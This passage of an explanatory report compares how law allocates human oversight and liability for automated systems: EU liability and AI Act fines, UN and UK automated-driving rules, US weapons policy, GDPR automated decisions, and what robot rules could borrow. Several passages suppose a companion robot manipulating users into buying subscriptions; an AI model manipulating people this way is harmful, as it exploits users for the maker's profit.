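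The injured person still bears the burden of proof, but the directive lightens it. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court will presume that the robot was defective if the maker refuses to do so, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions, so it has good reason to keep reliable logs.

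The directive covers only makers and others in the supply chain, so a care home that left an untrained person in charge would answer under national negligence law instead. It applies to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage, but not to purely financial losses. A woman whom a companion robot talks into buying an expensive subscription could not use the directive to recover her money, even if the sales pitch crossed a red line.

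Injured American workers usually claim workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault but generally prevents them from suing their employer. They can still sue the robot's maker under state law. China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products and requires them to warn users or recall a product when they discover a defect after sale. It allows punitive damages if a producer knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone.

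### Fines, and whether red lines deter

The largest fines in the EU's AI Act are for prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company that engages in these practices can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Seven per cent is the higher figure when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros would risk at most 700,000 euros.

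Penalties for breaching control duties will vary by country. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The penalty for an AI-driven machine without proper oversight controls will therefore come from the Machinery Regulation, which lets member states set the amounts. The regulation requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and it allows criminal penalties for serious breaches.

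As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone for a practice prohibited by the AI Act. The bans have applied since February 2025, but their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office, part of the Commission, took its first formal steps under the Act on 29 August, when it requested information from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests did not concern robots. A ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December. The Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta the same day, but under a different law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence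 pushback* (2026).

Advocates of red lines say that a clear ban with a heavy penalty deters companies. There have been no fines so far, so nobody can test this directly for robots, but deterrence should depend on the likely size of the fine, the chance of receiving one and the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose a robot maker with a turnover of 1 billion euros can earn an extra 5 million by having its companion robot plead with users to buy things. The maximum fine is 70 million. If regulators always imposed the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 1 in 14 to deter a maker that cared only about money. If they usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed about 70 per cent.

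The size of the fine therefore matters less than whether anyone detects the breach and acts on it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes campaigners who told the Commission that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. One of them expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Dividing enforcement between regulators may not help. The AI Office handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities handle most others. Two companion robots marketed the same way could have different regulators because one runs its maker's own model and the other runs another company's.

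A recent data-protection case is better evidence that breaching a duty to involve people can lead to a penalty. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a European authority acted on complaints from 171 people and imposed a substantial fine on an online platform that deactivated accounts automatically, with no human assessment. The company can still appeal, and the case concerned data-protection law, not the AI Act or robots.

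Those people knew that they had lost their accounts and their income. A warehouse worker knows when a vehicle has hit her, and her employer may have to report it. Users of a manipulative companion robot may not realise that it has manipulated them, and some will defend it. To enforce that red line, regulators would have to buy the robots themselves and talk to them for weeks, or ask relatives who see the users' bank statements.

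## What other regulated fields ask of the human

An inspector can find out who may stop a warehouse robot, but no law sets how quickly that person must respond. Lawmakers have spent longer on the human's role in automated driving, weapons, and computer decisions about people, such as loan refusals and dismissals. In each field they have had to consider who the human is, what they must know, how long they have to respond, what happens if they do nothing, and who is liable.

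### Ten seconds to take over a car

Automated lane keeping lets a car steer, accelerate and brake by itself while the driver does something else. Regulation 157, which sets the international rules for it, took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires it to issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take back control. The car must keep driving in the meantime and make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stops with its hazard lights on in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure, such as a brake fault,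 it may start this manoeuvre at once.

The ten-second requirement applies more to the car than to the driver. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while it brakes, so it must be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after signalling the driver to take over. Drivers in takeover experiments needed about 2.7 seconds on average, so ten seconds also gives slower drivers time to respond. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

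The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand. It must also find at least two signs from the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues the demand no more than 15 seconds later. If the maker has used all the time the regulation allows and a driver faints just after the last sign, the car could drive for 55 seconds before it begins to stop, covering about two kilometres at top speed.

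The system switches off after a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The car may not move again until a person makes it move, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

### Newer driving rules with fewer numbers

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems, including those in cars that never need a driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor their vehicles on the road and record safety data.

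The two texts share their technical requirements but take effect in different ways. Countries that use the global technical regulation have to bring it into their own law. The United States is expected to start that process, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, but it may decline to adopt the text if it gives its reasons. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it.

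The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect after about a month.

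According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules separate automated driving systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

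These rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. They rely mainly on the safety case, in which the maker argues from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Sidley noted that the draft contained general requirements, such as not causing collisions, but no quantitative performance requirements. That allows room for new designs, but more depends on the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

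The idea of a safe stop also has a gap. In April 2026 the engineers' association SAE pointed out that the draft did not define an "unsafe stop location", or require makers to report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in such a place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal). A hospital would have the same problem if a robot stopped correctly but in front of the only lift.

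### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in a given place and circumstances. Travelling autonomously means that nobody is watching the road to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only because an alert person supervises it therefore fails the test, whereas many robot rules count such a person as a safeguard.

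Some of these vehicles will still carry a user-in-charge, defined in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. She commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. The chapter on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) ends this immunity once the vehicle has issued a transition demand and the time for taking over has run out. The immunity also doesn't cover her condition or qualifications, so she can't be drunk or unlicensed.

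Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge and may travel empty. The law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a licensed operator must oversee them. The operator keeps the vehicle roadworthy and responds to incidents such as breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Every authorised vehicle, with or without a user-in-charge, also needs an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives and will be listed on a public register. If an automated car injures someone while driving itself, an earlier Act makes the insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

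39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation of an automated driving feature must state how people engage and disengage it and where it may operate. By contrast, a robot's CE mark doesn't show that anyone has approved the robot for a particular hospital ward.

Nobody can yet tell how well the British scheme works. In June 2026 the UK had listed no vehicles as automated, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), and the government aims to finish the detailed rules by the second half of 2027. The draft safety principles in the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* leave the handover to the user-in-charge for other rules to settle. Parliament has decided who is to blame before and after a handover, but the time the user-in-charge will have to take over is still undecided.

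### Responsibility by level in China

China's science ministry instead assigned responsibility by level of automation, from 0 to 5, in its driving guidelines of July 2025. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, the human driver is usually responsible up to level 2, where the system only assists. At level 5, where the system can drive anywhere, the system is mainly responsible unless a user steps in, though a person or company must still answer for it.

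Levels 3 and 4 cover cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. At these levels, the guidelines make responsibility depend on the situation, and either the user or the system may bear it. An injured person most needs a clear answer here, because control can pass between the user and the system during one journey. But the guidelines also require developers to record their algorithms and models clearly and keep them open to checks, which helps an investigator decide afterwards who was responsible.

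Levels of autonomy would be harder to apply to robots. Within two minutes, a home-care robot might choose its own path to the kitchen, ask permission to open the fridge, and let its user steer the arm. A single level for the whole robot would fit at most one of those tasks.

### Weapons and the meaning of "meaningful"

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted people to have such control over each individual attack. Philosophers later applied the phrase to civilian machines.

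The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, since the right level differs between a system that shoots down incoming missiles and one that hunts for vehicles. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a commander may exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

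The directive is more definite about other parts of the human's role. Operators need training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or get further input from the operator. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, and a commander can face prosecution for breaking it. But the directive sets no minimum time for a human decision.

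A person who approves every target also needs time to check each one. The Straits Times reports that AI can vastly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time from finding one to striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. If software proposed 200 targets an hour to one officer, she would have 18 seconds for each. Her approval would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, though she could hardly check anything in that time.

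Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before a review conference of the weapons convention in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

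On 21 November the conference agreed on two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted more. Campaigners quoted in an Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, called it a "watered-down mandate".

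The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. A robot regulator could copy this combination of red lines and control duties, but would need to use the word "unpredictable" carefully. A literal ban on unpredictable robots would cover almost every robot with a learned controller, including those with a reliable monitor.

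### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a bank's software refusing them a mortgage. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then the person affected can usually give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

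European data-protection authorities expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to look at all the relevant data. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a person's request. If its reviewer does nothing, the decision stays in place, but the authorities can fine the organisation and the person can claim compensation.

A company could easily get around Article 22 if it only had to have software produce a score and a person sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

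The same reasoning could help with robots, although the ruling does not cover them. If a nurse approves every lift a robot proposes, she may be judging each one, or she may be pressing the button and leaving the decision to the robot. An inspector can't tell which from her approval rate, because the proposals may all have been good. The inspector would have to see how she responds to a bad proposal.

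Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act is also looser than Article 22, because it allows many more fully automated decisions as long as people can get information, object and obtain a human review. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

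In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone. The law both bans a use of AI and requires that a person be involved. Its effect depends largely on how a court would read "alone" if a manager confirmed forty dismissals in one morning.

These laws can already affect workplaces with robots. A fleet of warehouse robots might record how often each worker blocks an aisle, and personnel software might use those records to dismiss the slowest workers. Data-protection law covers such a dismissal even if no robot ever came too close to the worker.

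### The answers side by side

The table puts the main rules beside those for robots. The last two rows summarise typical cases and would differ between countries.

| Field | Who the human is | What she must know | How long she has | If she does nothing | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car under Regulation 157 | A driver in the seat | How to drive and take over | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | The car stops by itself | Depends on national law |
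| British car with no user-in-charge | Staff of a licensed operator | Detailed rules to come | Detailed rules to come | The car has to drive safely without her | Self-driving entity for the driving, operator for upkeep and incidents |
| Weapon under the US directive | Commander and operator | The weapon and the law of war | No figure | The weapon should stay within the intended time and area, or break off | Commander and state, under the law of war |
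| Automated decision under the GDPR | A reviewer who can change the result | The facts of the case | Usually a month to answer a request | The decision stands | The organisation that decides |
| Factory robot | Operator or maintenance worker | The task, the safeguards and how to cut the power | No figure, and safety functions don't wait for her | A protective stop | Employer and maker |
| Service robot | A nurse, a remote supervisor or the user | Varies, and often nothing for a home user | No figure | Depends on the design | Maker for defects, deployer for negligence |

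The factory robot's row has few gaps because the fence or the scanner provides most of the protection. The service robot depends more on people, and its row has the vaguest answers.

### What robot rules could borrow

The most useful rule to borrow from these fields would be a handover time that sets requirements for the machine. Suppose a hospital delivery robot that asks for help slows to 0.3 metres per second, sounds an alarm after 5 seconds and heads for a parking bay if nobody has answered after 20. It travels 6 metres in those 20 seconds, so the maker would have to show that it can cover that distance in a busy corridor without help. If its sensors are too badly damaged for that, it should stop at once, as a car may after a severe failure.

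A fixed time limit would also reveal understaffing. If one supervisor had ten robots that each worked for half an hour and then needed two minutes of help, about half of the requests would still be waiting after 20 seconds, according to the queueing model used for supervisors. Those robots would then go to their bays. Within a day, the hospital would notice the shortage because medicine was going undelivered, and it could hire another supervisor or use fewer robots.

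The check that a driver is available would suit dangerous tasks such as lifting a patient. The nurse could hold down a switch at the bedside, which would give enough information for a two-minute lift. Cars also watch the driver's eyes and head, but a robot that tracked a nurse's gaze for a whole shift would be intrusive and would collect data her manager might misuse.

A default safe action transfers well to robots if the rules also list bad places to stop. For a delivery robot, these might include lift doors, fire exits and the space beside a bed. Makers should report stops in those places even when nobody gets hurt.

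Licensing would make most sense for companies that supervise many robots from a distance. A company that watches 5,000 home robots at night could need a licence with conditions on response times, staffing and backup connections. A regulator could suspend the licence after repeated missed calls, without proving that any of them caused an injury. A daughter who helps her mother with one robot shouldn't need a licence, though she should practise beforehand. The costs of licensing would favour large companies, and the regulator would need enough staff to check the call records.

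Britain's immunity for users-in-charge would partly answer the complaint that overseers only take the blame. A similar rule for nurses could free them from blame for a robot's movements until the robot had requested help in a way they could notice and given them time to respond. The rule should not cover a nurse who switched off the alarm. It would also push makers to design clear requests, since makers would remain responsible if a request was unclear.

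The comparison with a competent human is harder to apply to robots. Suppose trained carers drop one patient in 50,000 lifts, a figure invented for this example. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot does no worse, testers would need about 150,000 lifts without a drop. A hospital that does 40 lifts a day would take more than ten years. To finish sooner, many hospitals would have to pool their data and use the same software throughout. Carmakers have the same statistical problem but can collect driving data much faster.

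### What does not carry over

Review after the fact works for a refused loan because the bank can still grant the loan a month later and compensate the applicant for the delay. No reviewer can reverse an injury, but the right to contest a decision is still useful for a robot's slower choices, such as which resident it visits first or whom it refuses to let through a door.

Even the driving rules assume a licensed person who sits facing the road and holds the controls of the machine she is taking over, and most robots have no such person. A nurse supervising a robot may be across the room with another patient, and may have no control except a stop button. A car can usually reduce the danger by braking, but a robot with someone in its arms may first have to put her down. Roads also have lanes, signs and traffic law, while there is no similar code for who goes first when a robot meets a resident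 with a walking frame in a narrow hall.

Military rules depend on ranks, orders and courts martial. Commanders choose a profession in which they answer for what their units do, but householders who buy a robot have not chosen such a role and can't order the maker to explain an update.

Pavement delivery robots do not yet have their own category in the UN rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 covers vehicle categories from light four-wheelers to lorries and buses, and expert groups working on the UN rules concluded that delivery robots might need a category in future. Until they get one, a robot that shares a crossing with automated cars may have no comparable duty to ask for help or find a safe place to stop.

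### Where robot rules are stricter, and where they are vaguer

Protective systems on factory robots have to meet stricter numerical requirements than the new global driving rules set for cars. Designers of factory robots have to meet set failure rates and calculate stopping distances, while a carmaker can argue in its safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable. Factory safeguards also don't depend on the operator's attention, while cars under Regulation 157 still depend on the driver to take over after a request to do so.

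The EU's Machinery Regulation is also stricter than the weapons rules in one respect. It confines self-evolving machines to a space defined in advance, while the US directive lets the commander decide how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate.

Service robots have vaguer rules than automated cars. Regulation 157 specifies when a demand for the driver to take over must escalate, how the car checks for a driver, and what someone must do before the system can be used again. For a robot on a hospital ward, the maker and the hospital decide all of this, and each may assume the other has done it. Even the European rules for self-driving machines set no response time for the supervisor.

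Car regulators also began with easy surroundings. They allowed automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic, and they initially capped its speed at 60 kilometres per hour. Home robots, by contrast, start among children and frail adults. The difference is partly justified because a 1,500-kilogram car at 60 kilometres per hour has about 4,000 times the kinetic energy of a 100-kilogram delivery robot at walking pace. That is a good reason for lighter rules on delivery robots, but not on robots that lift people, because a frail patient can break a hip in a 60-centimetre fall.
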